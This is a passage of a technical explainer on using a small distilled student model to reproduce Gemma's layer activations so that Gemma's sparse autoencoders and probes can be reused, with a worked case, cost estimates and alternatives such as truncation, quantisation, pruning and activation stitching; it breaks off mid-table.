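# Using a small distilled model as a stand-in for a large one, so that the large model's interpretability tools still apply

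## What ties an interpretability tool to one model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. Most of its tools work on one network at a time. A widely used example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a short list of features, with labels such as "French text" or "scam email". Building an SAE takes a lot of compute, and using it means running the model it belongs to on every text one wants to examine. One way to reduce the compute needed to run the large model, the teacher, is to train a much smaller model, the student, as a stand-in. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal numbers, and the teacher's SAE is then applied to the student's output. There is only one public worked example of exactly this, a 40-million-parameter student of one of Google's Gemma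 models, along with a handful of closely related pieces of work.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, which starts as the token's original vector. Every layer reads from the running vector through one matrix and adds its result back through another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a residual stream. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

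An activation, written h, is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token. A 500-token document yields 500 activations at each layer. Some users average these into one vector for the whole document, called a pooled representation.

### Probes, contrast vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools. A researcher collects activations h from labelled examples, say polite and rude messages, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. A contrast vector takes even less work, since it is just the mean activation over one class of text minus the mean over another. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses such vectors to change the language in which a model answers. Each vector is the mean activation on tokens of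 the target language minus the mean on English tokens, over 100 paired examples from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The dot product of h with a contrast vector measures how far a text leans towards one class, and adding the vector to the residual stream pushes the model's output towards that class.

With both of these the researcher has to name the concept in advance. An SAE finds its own. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's public SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, define it by two equations:

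f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It maps h, which has n numbers, to f(h), which has M numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. M is much larger than n. Row i of W_enc is the direction the encoder uses to detect feature i. The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the direction that feature i contributes, so the reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's strength.

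The function σ makes most of the strengths exactly zero. Early SAEs used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which has a threshold θ for each feature, learned in training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 0.5, an input of 0.8 stays 0.8 and an input of 0.3 becomes 0. The threshold determines which features count as present without changing their strength. Training minimises the squared error between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty of λ times the number of active features. After training, a person or another language model labels a feature by looking at texts on which it fires and writing a description.

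Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an entry in a public catalogue of SAEs, describes an SAE with 16,384 features that is tied to one model, Gemma 2 2B, and one location, the residual stream immediately after layer 12. Even there, replacing the true activation with the SAE's reconstruction slightly raises the model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss), from 2.94 to 3.05. Removing the activation entirely raises it to 12.44.

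### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

All three tools start by taking dot products between h and fixed directions. Their results therefore depend on what each coordinate of h represents, which the model's behaviour does not determine.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, and its SAE has two features, "French" along the direction (1, 0) and "legal" along (0, 1). Biases are zero and σ is ReLU. A French sentence gives h = (2, 0), so the SAE outputs French 2, legal 0. If the next layer reads the activation with weights (1, 3), it receives 1×2 + 3×0 = 2. When the model's activations and weights are both rotated by 90 degrees, the activation becomes (0, 2), the weights become (−3, 1), and the next layer still receives −3×0 + 1×2 = 2. The model therefore writes the same text, but the old SAE now outputs French 0, legal 2. The error is harder to notice after a rotation of 30 degrees.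 The activation becomes (1.73, 1.00), so the SAE still detects French but also wrongly detects legal. In this toy model, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases, so reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

The same trick works on a full transformer. Suppose one of its blocks computes F(x) = W_out φ(W_in x), where φ is the model's own nonlinear function, and Q is any rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity. We can replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out, then feed in Qx instead of x. Since W_in QᵀQx equals W_in x, φ receives the same numbers as before. The block's output is now QF(x), and adding it to the stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old stream rotated. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this argument and the one complication, which is the normalisation step between blocks. RMSNorm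 divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, but engineers can fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices first.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) took a 200-million-parameter model with RMSNorm and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss, initially about 3.02, changed by less than it does when the same model is trained from a different random seed. Models trained from scratch with random rotations built in also did as well as the ordinary one. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations for a practical purpose, removing extreme values so that a model can run on 4-bit numbers. The rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, but a sparse autoencoder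 (SAE) built for the original would not correctly decode the rotated copy's residual stream.

Coordinates in trained transformers are not completely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a typical layer of their model had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with abnormally large values. They suspect that Adam, the usual training algorithm, causes this because it rescales each coordinate separately. This is little help in moving an SAE between models, because nothing in that mechanism would make coordinate 400 mean the same thing in both.

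Someone who knew Q could rotate the SAE to match by replacing W_enc with W_enc Qᵀ and multiplying the decoder's matrix and constant by Q. For two separately trained models, Q is unknown, and the relation between them is probably not a pure rotation anyway. The usual approximation is to fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant).

Tools are tied to a single layer for a different reason. Layers of one model share the same stream and therefore the same coordinates, but the stream's contents and scale change with depth. Lieberum and colleagues report that the size of activations varies over several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer, so a threshold learned in one place would be badly off in another. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs for each layer of Gemma 3, and their technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, still lists matching features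 across adjacent layers as an open problem.

In the same paper, McDougall and colleagues made an exception for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They took the base models' SAEs and trained them a little further on chat data, since earlier work had found that most features carry over from a base model to its chat version. Unlike a student trained from scratch, a chat model starts as a copy of the base model's weights, so it presumably inherits the base model's coordinates too.

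### Why matching the outputs is not enough

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In output distillation, the usual form, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and this can copy ability very well. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter student that beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a range of benchmarks.

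In the ideal case, such a student would share its teacher's coordinates only up to a linear map. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) restates a theorem for models that score each possible next token by a dot product, as language models do. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, have equally wide final representations, and use every dimension of that space, then the final representation of one is A times that of the other, for some invertible matrix A. That matrix can rotate, stretch and shear, and any of these is enough to stop the teacher's SAE from working on the student. The theorem covers only the last representation before the output, so it gives no guarantee about earlier layers such as layer 12.

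Real students never match their teachers exactly, and a near-match guarantees less. In distillation, the match is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations. In the paper's construction, the two models arrange the same clusters of inputs in different orders around the representation space. Lengthening the vectors that represent the labels makes both models almost certain of the same answers, so the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero, but the arrangements don't change.

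That is a worst case, but the 2026 paper gives some reason to doubt that trained students do better. In its experiments, linear probes could barely recover the teacher's human-readable concepts from student image classifiers distilled by KL divergence. Students trained to match the teacher's raw scores (logits) kept much more of them. The experiments were small and used synthetic and image data, with no language models, so they show that the failure occurs in practice but not how often it would occur in a student of Gemma.

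### The proposal

Activation distillation avoids the problem by making the teacher's coordinates the training target. The student S takes in text and puts out a vector of the same width as the teacher's activation at a chosen layer, and training drives down the distance between the two until

S(text) ≈ h_teacher(text)

after which one applies the teacher's SAE to the student, computing f(S(text)) where one would have computed f(h_teacher(text)). A rotated copy of the right vector now counts as an error, which it would not under output distillation. The student's own inner layers may use whatever coordinates they like, as only its output has to line up. Everything then hangs on the ≈ sign, because an SAE has thousands of thresholds and a small error in h can push a feature across one.

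This differs from training a new SAE on the student, which produces a dictionary of the student's own features, all of which need new labels. That dictionary does not directly describe the teacher. Training a new SAE is the right choice when the student is itself the object of study, as distilled models are in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*.

Other work shrinks the SAE instead of the model. *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders* reduces a dictionary of about 65,000 features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, to a core of 197 that survived seven rounds of selection. Computing those 197 features still requires running Gemma. seq2feature is closer to the proposal. The forum post *Competitive AI safety is the loss function to make sure AI* describes it as a 5.3-megabyte probe that predicts the features of a Gemma 9B SAE from text alone. A student that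 reproduces the activation h can in principle work with all of the teacher's tools, but seq2feature never produces h, so its output can't be used with others such as a probe or a contrast vector.

Distillation can also be used to explain a model. The forum post *Sparse MLP distillation* replaces one component of a tiny story-writing model with a wider copy in which few units are active at once. The theory is that a copy with the same inputs and outputs probably works the same way and will be easier to understand. The researcher examines that copy, whereas the student in the proposal only has to produce the right vector, and nobody needs to understand how it does so.

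### What a suite of SAEs costs

Probes and contrast vectors take little compute to refit on a new model, so the case for reuse rests mostly on SAEs. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 of them, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, with over 30 million features between them. Lieberum and colleagues trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole effort took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The successor covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds related tools that span several layers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), it required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first, and has over a trillion trained parameters.

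A student doesn't reduce that cost, which someone must already have paid. It can reduce the cost of running the teacher, which is large compared with the cost of storage. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. But an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B needs only the first half of the model's 42 layers, so the student's saving should be measured against half a run of the teacher. The student's training targets are also teacher activations, so the teacher has to process the whole training text before the student saves anything. The student is therefore worthwhile for someone who plans to run far more text through it than it took to train it.

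## A worked case: a 40-million-parameter student of a Gemma model

Ethan Fast published the one direct test of this proposal in 2026, as an informal post with a command-line tool. He wanted to examine large collections of documents with an SAE, but running a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model over them was too slow. So he trained a student of about 40 million parameters to reproduce Gemma's activations, and applied Gemma's interpretability tools to the student's output.

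The student runs over 100 times faster than the teacher and is nearly as good at telling AI-written text from human text. Its agreement with the teacher on individual SAE features is much weaker, particularly on text from a source it never trained on. These are Fast's measurements of one student from a single training run, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

### The teacher and its dictionary

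Fast's target was the residual stream at layer 17, which he read with a dictionary of about 16,000 features. These details fit Gemma 3 4B and Google DeepMind's second suite of SAEs. Neuronpedia lists a dictionary of this width for layer 17 of the base model, and its entry for the model, *gemma-3-4b*, opens on that dictionary by default.

Google DeepMind numbers layers from zero and places its residual-stream SAEs after each layer has added its output, so "layer 17" means the residual stream after the eighteenth layer. Anyone repeating the experiment has to train the student on the stream at that point.

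Google DeepMind's technical paper lists SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 4B, so Fast is wrong about the full release when he writes that, among the middle layers, only 12, 14 and 17 have them. Layer 17 was still a sensible choice, because the selection is larger at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The residual-stream SAEs at those layers range from about 16,000 features to a million. The remaining layers have just two widths, 16,000 and 262,000, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

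The sample code on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for the chat model's SAEs, could confuse readers. It requests layer 12 from a folder that, according to the page, covers only the four selected depths. Layer 12 is one of those depths for the 12B model, but not for the 4B model.

The width of the dictionary probably matters more than the layer. Google DeepMind recommends the 262,000-feature version for most people looking for features linked to a particular behaviour, but Fast used the smallest. In wider dictionaries, a broad feature often splits into several finer ones. A student that can distinguish gardening from cookery might not be able to distinguish pruning from planting, so his agreement figures might be lower with a wider dictionary.

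### The student and what it learns to produce

The student has four transformer layers. Its target is the teacher's pooled representation of a document, which for T tokens is:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Fast trained the student for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data) on 100,000 documents from RAID, a public benchmark of human-written and machine-generated text for testing AI-text detectors.

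Averaging makes the student's task much easier. For a 500-token document, it has to get one vector right instead of 500, and errors at individual tokens can cancel out. But averaging also loses information. A feature with strength 50 on one token and zero on the other 499 has an average strength of 0.1, the same as a feature with strength 0.1 on every token. The student's output can't show which sentence a feature came from, and a brief but important passage may barely affect the average.

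A pooled vector also can't be fed back into the teacher, because the teacher's remaining layers need a separate vector for every token. Fast did not train a token-level student, so his experiment does not show whether a student this small could produce activations good enough for the teacher to continue from.

An earlier informal project, *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, ran the SAE on each token first and then averaged the 24,576 feature strengths over the text. It used GPT-2, a much smaller model, and texts cut to 49 tokens. This order applies the encoder to single tokens, as its makers intended. It isn't possible with Fast's student, which produces only the average activation and not the separate ones.

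### How much the speed is worth

A speed-up of 100 times is about what the parameter counts would suggest, since 4 billion divided by 40 million is 100. That ratio compares the student with a complete run of the teacher. Compared with a run that stops after layer 17, it would be roughly 50. The right comparison for Fast's figure depends on how one would otherwise run the teacher.

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of when such a student pays for itself. Take the cost of running the teacher on one document as one unit:

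- Running the teacher on the 100,000 training documents costs 100,000 units.
- Twenty epochs come to 2 million student passes. A training pass costs about three times as much as an ordinary one, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice the compute of running the model. At one hundredth of a unit per ordinary pass, training costs about 60,000 units.
- Each new document then costs 0.01 units.

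On these assumptions, and with documents of equal length, training and running the student takes less computation than running the teacher after about 162,000 new documents. If the true speed ratio is 50, this rises to about 225,000. At the higher ratio, training the student and running it on a million documents takes about 170,000 units, and the teacher would need nearly six times as much. For ten million documents, the student takes about 260,000 units and the teacher would need 38 times as much. Someone who downloads Fast's finished student skips the training but has to accept his choice of layer and training text.

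### Telling AI text from human text

Fast's simplest test scored each document by the dot product of its pooled representation with a contrast vector between AI-written and human-written text. Pooling doesn't hurt this kind of score, because the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products.

The student reached an AUC of 0.93, against 0.95 for the teacher. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Out of 100 such pairs, the teacher puts about 5 in the wrong order and the student about 7. For sorting a large collection, the student's speed outweighs this small increase in errors.

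The AUC result is weaker evidence that the student matches the teacher, because AUC compares each model's scores with the true labels, not with the other model's scores. The two models could disagree about many individual documents and still have similar AUCs, and a detector with no connection to Gemma could also reach 0.93. The training data also suited the task, since RAID was built to test this distinction. A contrast vector for something RAID seldom covers, such as legal threats, might do worse.

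### Reading the SAE's features

When Fast applied the SAE's encoder to pooled vectors, the results were unusable, probably because its thresholds suit single tokens and not averages. He used the decoder instead, and scored each feature by projecting the pooled vector onto its decoder direction dᵢ:

scoreᵢ = dᵢ · h̄

Google DeepMind kept every decoder direction at length one during training, so no feature can get a high score just by having a longer vector. As with the contrast vector, the document's score is the average of the scores its tokens would get.

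These scores differ from the feature strengths that an SAE normally gives. In the medium-sparsity SAEs, including the one Neuronpedia lists for this layer, only about 30 to 60 features are active on a typical token. Projection has no threshold, so nearly all of the 16,000 features get a positive or negative score, and a feature can score well just because its direction is close to that of another feature.

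A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how a modest error in the student's vector can change the top feature. Suppose the "gardening" direction is (1, 0) and the "farming" direction is (0.8, 0.6), both of length one. A document about gardening has the pooled vector (3, 0). Gardening scores 3, but farming scores 0.8×3 + 0.6×0 = 2.4, though the document has nothing to do with farms. Suppose the student's version of the vector is (2.5, 1). It points in nearly the same direction as the teacher's (the cosine similarity is 0.93), but gardening now scores 2.5 and farming scores 0.8×2.5 + 0.6×1 = 2.6.

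Fast compared the two models' scores by their correlation across the features and by the overlap between each model's 20 highest-scoring features. He used RAID documents held out from training, and data from Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector.

| Student compared with teacher | Held-out RAID | Pangram data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of about 16,000 feature scores | 0.79 | 0.58 |
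| Overlap of top 20 features | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The student's top 20 features included about 12 of the teacher's top 20 on RAID and 6 or 7 on the Pangram data, assuming overlap means the share of the 20 that appear in both lists. Picking at random from 16,000 features would give far fewer matches, but that baseline is easy to beat if some features score highly on almost every document.

I think the overlap matters more than the correlation in practice, because people who read a document's features usually look at the top of the list.

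Even on familiar text, about 8 of the 20 features in the student's list would be missing from the teacher's. On the Pangram data, most of them (13 or 14) would be missing.

The contrast vector can work well despite this because it uses only one direction, along which the two kinds of text differ on average. An error in the student matters only if it is large enough to move a document past others of the opposite class. A top-20 list depends on thousands of directions at once, and the scores near the cut-off may be so close together that small errors change the list.

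### Examples and feature labels

Fast also illustrates the method with examples about gardening and class registration. How convincing these examples are depends on the features' labels, which can be unreliable. For example, Neuronpedia labels feature 3480 of the chat model's layer-17 dictionary "simplified explanations and code documentation". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, wrote that label, and the entry has no score for the label's accuracy. The tokens the feature promotes most are single characters such as "i", "y" and "e", which give the label little support.

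In Google DeepMind's check for such labels, a language model sees the label and a shuffled set of texts and has to pick out the ones on which the feature fires. But even a label that passes describes the texts on which the encoder activates the feature, whereas Fast's scores come from the decoder. In the made-up example above, "farming" could therefore be an accurate label and still appear near the top of the list for a document about gardening. The overlap figures avoid this problem because they compare the student with the teacher feature by feature, without using the labels.

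## Alternatives to training a student

Training a student takes work and compute before it saves any, and other ways to read a teacher's features across a large collection of text take less. The simplest gives exactly the teacher's activations for about half the compute. Whether a student is worth training depends on how much text someone has to process.

### When a student pays for itself

The break-even count, N*, is the number of new documents at which building and running a student costs the same as running the teacher:

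N* = (cost of collecting teacher activations + cost of training) / (teacher cost per document − student cost per document)

The first cost is easy to overlook, but the teacher has to process every training document once. Suppose training uses D documents for E epochs, and the student costs a fraction r of what the teacher costs per document. If a training pass again costs three times as much as an ordinary one, then:

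N* = D × (1 + 3Er) / (1 − r)

However fast the student is, the break-even number of documents, N*, can't be lower than D, the number it was trained on. Training a student on 100,000 documents is therefore never worthwhile for someone with only 80,000 to read. If the student is 100 times as fast as the large model (r = 0.01), N* is 1.62 × D after 20 epochs of training, as in the Gemma case, and 1.16 × D after five.

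The teacher's compute in this formula should be the minimum needed to get its activations. For the Gemma student, with the teacher stopped at layer 17 (0.53 of a full run), N* is 100,000 × (0.53 + 0.60) / (0.53 − 0.01), or about 217,000. If better software then halves the teacher's compute again, N* rises to about 339,000.

Labour can matter far more than any of this. In a made-up but plausible example, a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and runs the shortened teacher on 20 documents a second, so a million documents take about 14 hours and cost $28. If building and checking the student takes $1,000 of labour, N* is about 37 million documents.

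N* also counts only new documents. Someone who wants to ask many questions about one fixed collection can run the teacher once and save the pooled vectors. Gemma 3 4B's activations have 2,560 numbers, so a pooled vector takes about 5 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, and a million of them take about 5 gigabytes. Applying each later contrast vector or decoder direction to the saved vectors takes almost no compute.

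A student is also unnecessary for text that the teacher generates. The teacher computes its middle-layer activations as it generates the text, so the only extra computation is running the SAE on them, provided the software gives access to them.

N* leaves out some reasons to want a student. A 40-million-parameter model can run on an ordinary laptop and return a result quickly, and either advantage may matter more than the total cost.

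### Stopping the teacher at the target layer

The activation after layer 17 does not depend on any later layer, so a program can load the teacher, discard the later layers and run only layers 0 to 17. This produces the same activation as a full run, apart from rounding, so every SAE, probe and contrast vector for that layer works unchanged.

Counting layers from zero, a run that stops after layer ℓ of a model with L layers costs about (ℓ + 1)/L of a full one. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers. At the four depths with the largest selection of SAEs, the cost is:

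- 29% of a full run at layer 9
- 53% at layer 17
- 68% at layer 22
- 88% at layer 29

The true saving is slightly larger, because the shortened model also skips the final step that scores every token in the vocabulary. It needs less memory too. But it can't be used to generate text or to test how a change at layer 17 would affect the model's predictions, since both require the removed layers.

A shortened model can keep some ability to generate text if a small replacement stands in for the removed layers. Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, built such models for a different purpose. They wanted to train a vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors a language model can take as input, without running a large Llama model throughout the training. They planned to train the encoder with a smaller surrogate and then attach it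 to the full model, which works only if both models process its vectors in the same way.

The surrogate for Llama 3B, which has 28 layers, keeps layers 0 to 15 and the last one, and replaces the 11 layers between with a single new layer. On yes-or-no questions about what an image contains, an encoder trained with the full model scored 81.7%, while one trained with the surrogate and then plugged into the full model scored 80.1%. When the surrogate replaced 11 early layers instead, the plugged-in encoder scored 2.7%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because the model often gave no usable answer.

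Yue and colleagues also trained a version of the good surrogate in which the early layers could change along with the new one. This improved the small model but made it a worse stand-in for the original Llama. Its score with its own encoder rose from 70.4% to 84.4%, yet when they plugged that encoder into Llama, the score was 22.3%. The early layers had started as exact copies of the teacher's, and ordinary training moved them far enough to break the match.

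An SAE for one of the early layers that the surrogate keeps unchanged would work perfectly on the surrogate, but it would work just as well on the teacher run only up to that layer. The replacement layer helps only someone who also wants predictions, and their quality varies by benchmark. The Llama 3B surrogate scored 58.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 60.7% for the original, but 57.2% against 73.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. The surrogates are also large; the one for Llama 70B has 37 billion parameters.

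### Quantising the teacher

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. The forum post *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* covers the case closest to the Gemma student, since it uses Gemma 3 4B and an SAE at layer 17. It also includes Gemma 3 12B at layer 24.

The main measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE's reconstruction doesn't capture. A lower value means a more accurate reconstruction.

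| | Unexplained variance, 4B | Unexplained variance, 12B | Change in prediction loss, 4B | Change in prediction loss, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0035 | 0.0042 | – | – |
| 8-bit | 0.0038 | 0.0041 | +0.55% | −0.30% |
| 4-bit | 0.0038 | 0.0044 | +1.99% | +2.69% |

The SAE reconstructs the quantised models' activations almost as well as the originals'. This is encouraging, but each figure compares a quantised model's activation only with its reconstruction, not with the activation the original model would have produced. In the toy example of a rotated model, the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly and still gave the wrong features.

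In the post's own check, quantisation moved the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's normal reconstruction error. A shift that large could change which features cross their thresholds without making the reconstruction worse. The post names a feature-by-feature comparison as the next step. Anyone planning to use a quantised teacher can do this with little compute by running a few hundred documents through both versions.

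I still expect 8-bit quantisation to alter the features much less than training a student does, because it rounds the teacher's own weights instead of learning new ones. Quantisation mostly saves memory. The 4-bit format in these tests converts weights back to 16-bit numbers for the arithmetic, so large jobs may not run much faster.

### Pruning the teacher

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. A newer one called Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it acts on:

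score = |weight| × size of its input

It then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of each matrix. A small weight survives if its input is usually large.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights from the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared how well the original SAEs and new SAEs trained on the pruned models' activations worked on the pruned models. In Gemma's residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. Replacing the activations there with the original SAE's reconstruction raised the pruned model's loss from 3.125 to 3.234, while using the new SAE's reconstruction raised it to 3.297.

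These figures make retraining look unnecessary, but the new SAE is a poor benchmark because it isn't sparse. About 4,659 of its features were active on a typical token, against 82 for the original. An SAE that uses thousands of features at once should reconstruct very well, but it loses the short list of active features that makes an SAE useful. This lack of sparsity probably explains why the new SAE did worse on some tests of individual features. The best single feature for a given concept classified texts with an average accuracy of 74.8% in the new SAE and 76.8% in the original.

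Gupte and colleagues show that the old SAE still works to some degree, but they don't show that it matches a properly trained new one. They also pruned the SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights left the explained variance at 86.7%, and removing half lowered it to 82.8%. Pruning the SAE saves little when the teacher uses most of the compute.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, give a reason to distrust reconstruction as a test. They applied Google DeepMind's SAEs to pruned copies of Gemma 3 1B and measured each copy's perplexity. A perplexity of 64 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

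| Gemma 3 1B | Perplexity | Variance unexplained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |

After Wanda prunes half of Gemma 3's weights, the model can no longer predict text at all, but the SAE still explains 97.6% of the variance in its activations. Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning. The Gemma 3 results don't support that conclusion, because the SAE's features would come from a broken model.

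One possible explanation is that a damaged model's activations become simpler and therefore easier to reconstruct. When Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on Gemma 3, the unexplained variance fell from 0.367 for the intact model to 0.241 for a copy with 60% of its weights removed. Another possible explanation is that a few very large coordinates make up most of the variance, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing only those accurately. Either effect could also raise a student's explained variance, so a high value is not enough to show that the student's features are correct.

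Gemma 2 2B held up better. Wanda at 30% raised the unexplained variance only from 0.267 to 0.283, and at 50% to 0.373.

Borobia and colleagues also matched features between SAEs trained on the intact and pruned models. They counted a feature as surviving if it and its counterpart were each other's nearest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When Wanda removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 67% of features survived, compared with 31% when it removed half. Frequent features survived least often. At 30% pruning, only 35% of the most frequent fifth survived, compared with 85% of the rarest fifth.

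Two SAEs trained on the same intact model from different random starting points shared under 4% of their features by the same measure, so the much higher survival figures probably depend on the SAEs being compared there having started from the same point.

Pruning scattered weights also saves no time unless the hardware or software can skip the zeros. Truncation is exact, so there seems to be little reason to choose this kind of pruning for reading features.

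### Reusing an SAE on a fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further, for example to turn a base model into a chat model. A fine-tuned model takes as much compute to run as the original, so reusing the original's SAE doesn't reduce the compute needed per document. But reusing it can avoid the need to build a new SAE, or a new student, for every version of the teacher.

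In the first tests, in 2024, SAEs trained at a middle layer of the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves. The base SAEs failed on a small group of tokens with unusually large activations. These were under 1% of all tokens, and many were the marker that opens a text. Training the Mistral SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed it, compared with 800 million to train one from scratch. The SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B didn't transfer, apparently because the chat model's weights are unusually far from the base model's.

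A follow-up in the same year compared how strongly individual features fired on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning, which is closer to what a reader of features needs to know. The average correlation was 0.96 for a version of Mistral trained on mathematics, but 0.39 for a version of Gemma 2B trained on Python code, though roughly a tenth of the sampled Gemma features still correlated above 0.8. The poorer match in Gemma was already visible in the raw activations, which can be compared without an SAE. Their average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma.

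Later work agrees with the favourable cases. Google DeepMind relied on the same property when it adapted Gemma 3's base SAEs to the chat models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the test to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. At most layers, inserting the base model's SAE into the instruction-tuned version had nearly the same effect on loss as inserting one trained on that version. The exception was layer 27, the deepest layer tested. Instruction tuning seems to change the last layers most, so reusing a base model's SAE is safer at a middle layer.

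Some researchers use an old SAE on a fine-tuned model because they expect its readings to change. They reason that the SAE stays fixed, so any change in the features must come from the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning on each of four tasks.

An SAE's output can change after fine-tuning for two reasons. The fine-tuned model may represent a concept more or less strongly, or it may represent it equally strongly in a slightly different direction. The SAE's output doesn't show which has happened. For someone who only wants to know whether a document is about gardening, a change in output caused by a change of direction is an error.

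### Mapping a small model's activations into the teacher's coordinates

Instead of training a student, one can take a small model that already exists and translate its activations. The usual translation is an affine map:

up(h) = A h + a

Here h is the small model's activation, A is a matrix and a is a constant vector. Only A and a need training, and the small model stays as it is. The map can also merge with the teacher's SAE, because the encoder starts with a matrix multiplication of its own:

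σ(W_enc (A h + a) + b_enc) = σ((W_enc A) h + (W_enc a + b_enc))

The right-hand side is an encoder for the small model that keeps the teacher's features, thresholds and labels. Once built, the map adds no computation at run time.

Chen and colleagues trained maps of this kind, which they call stitches, between models of different sizes in the same family. They fitted one map up to the larger model and one down to the smaller. Writing h_S for the small model's activation and h_T for the large one's, they minimised:

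|up(h_S) − h_T|² + |down(h_T) − h_S|² + α |down(up(h_S)) − h_S|² + α |up(down(h_T)) − h_T|²

The first two terms make each map's output match the other model. The last two penalise the maps for failing to undo each other. Setting α = 1 worked well. Applying the teacher's SAE to a small model requires only the upward map, but Chen and colleagues found that the extra terms made the maps more accurate.

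They fixed a layer in the small model and picked the layer in the large one whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The training text was 180,000 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For Gemma, each passage had 128 tokens, so the 9B model had to process about 23 million tokens. That equals 46,000 documents of 500 tokens, so if documents are that long, collecting the data took less computation than it did for the Gemma student.

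#### How much the map loses

To test a stitch, Chen and colleagues ran the small model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activations into the large model's activation space, and ran the large model's remaining layers on them to complete the prediction. A stand-in needs this small-to-large mapping because the large model's tools would receive the same mapped activations.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small model mapped into large |
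|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) |
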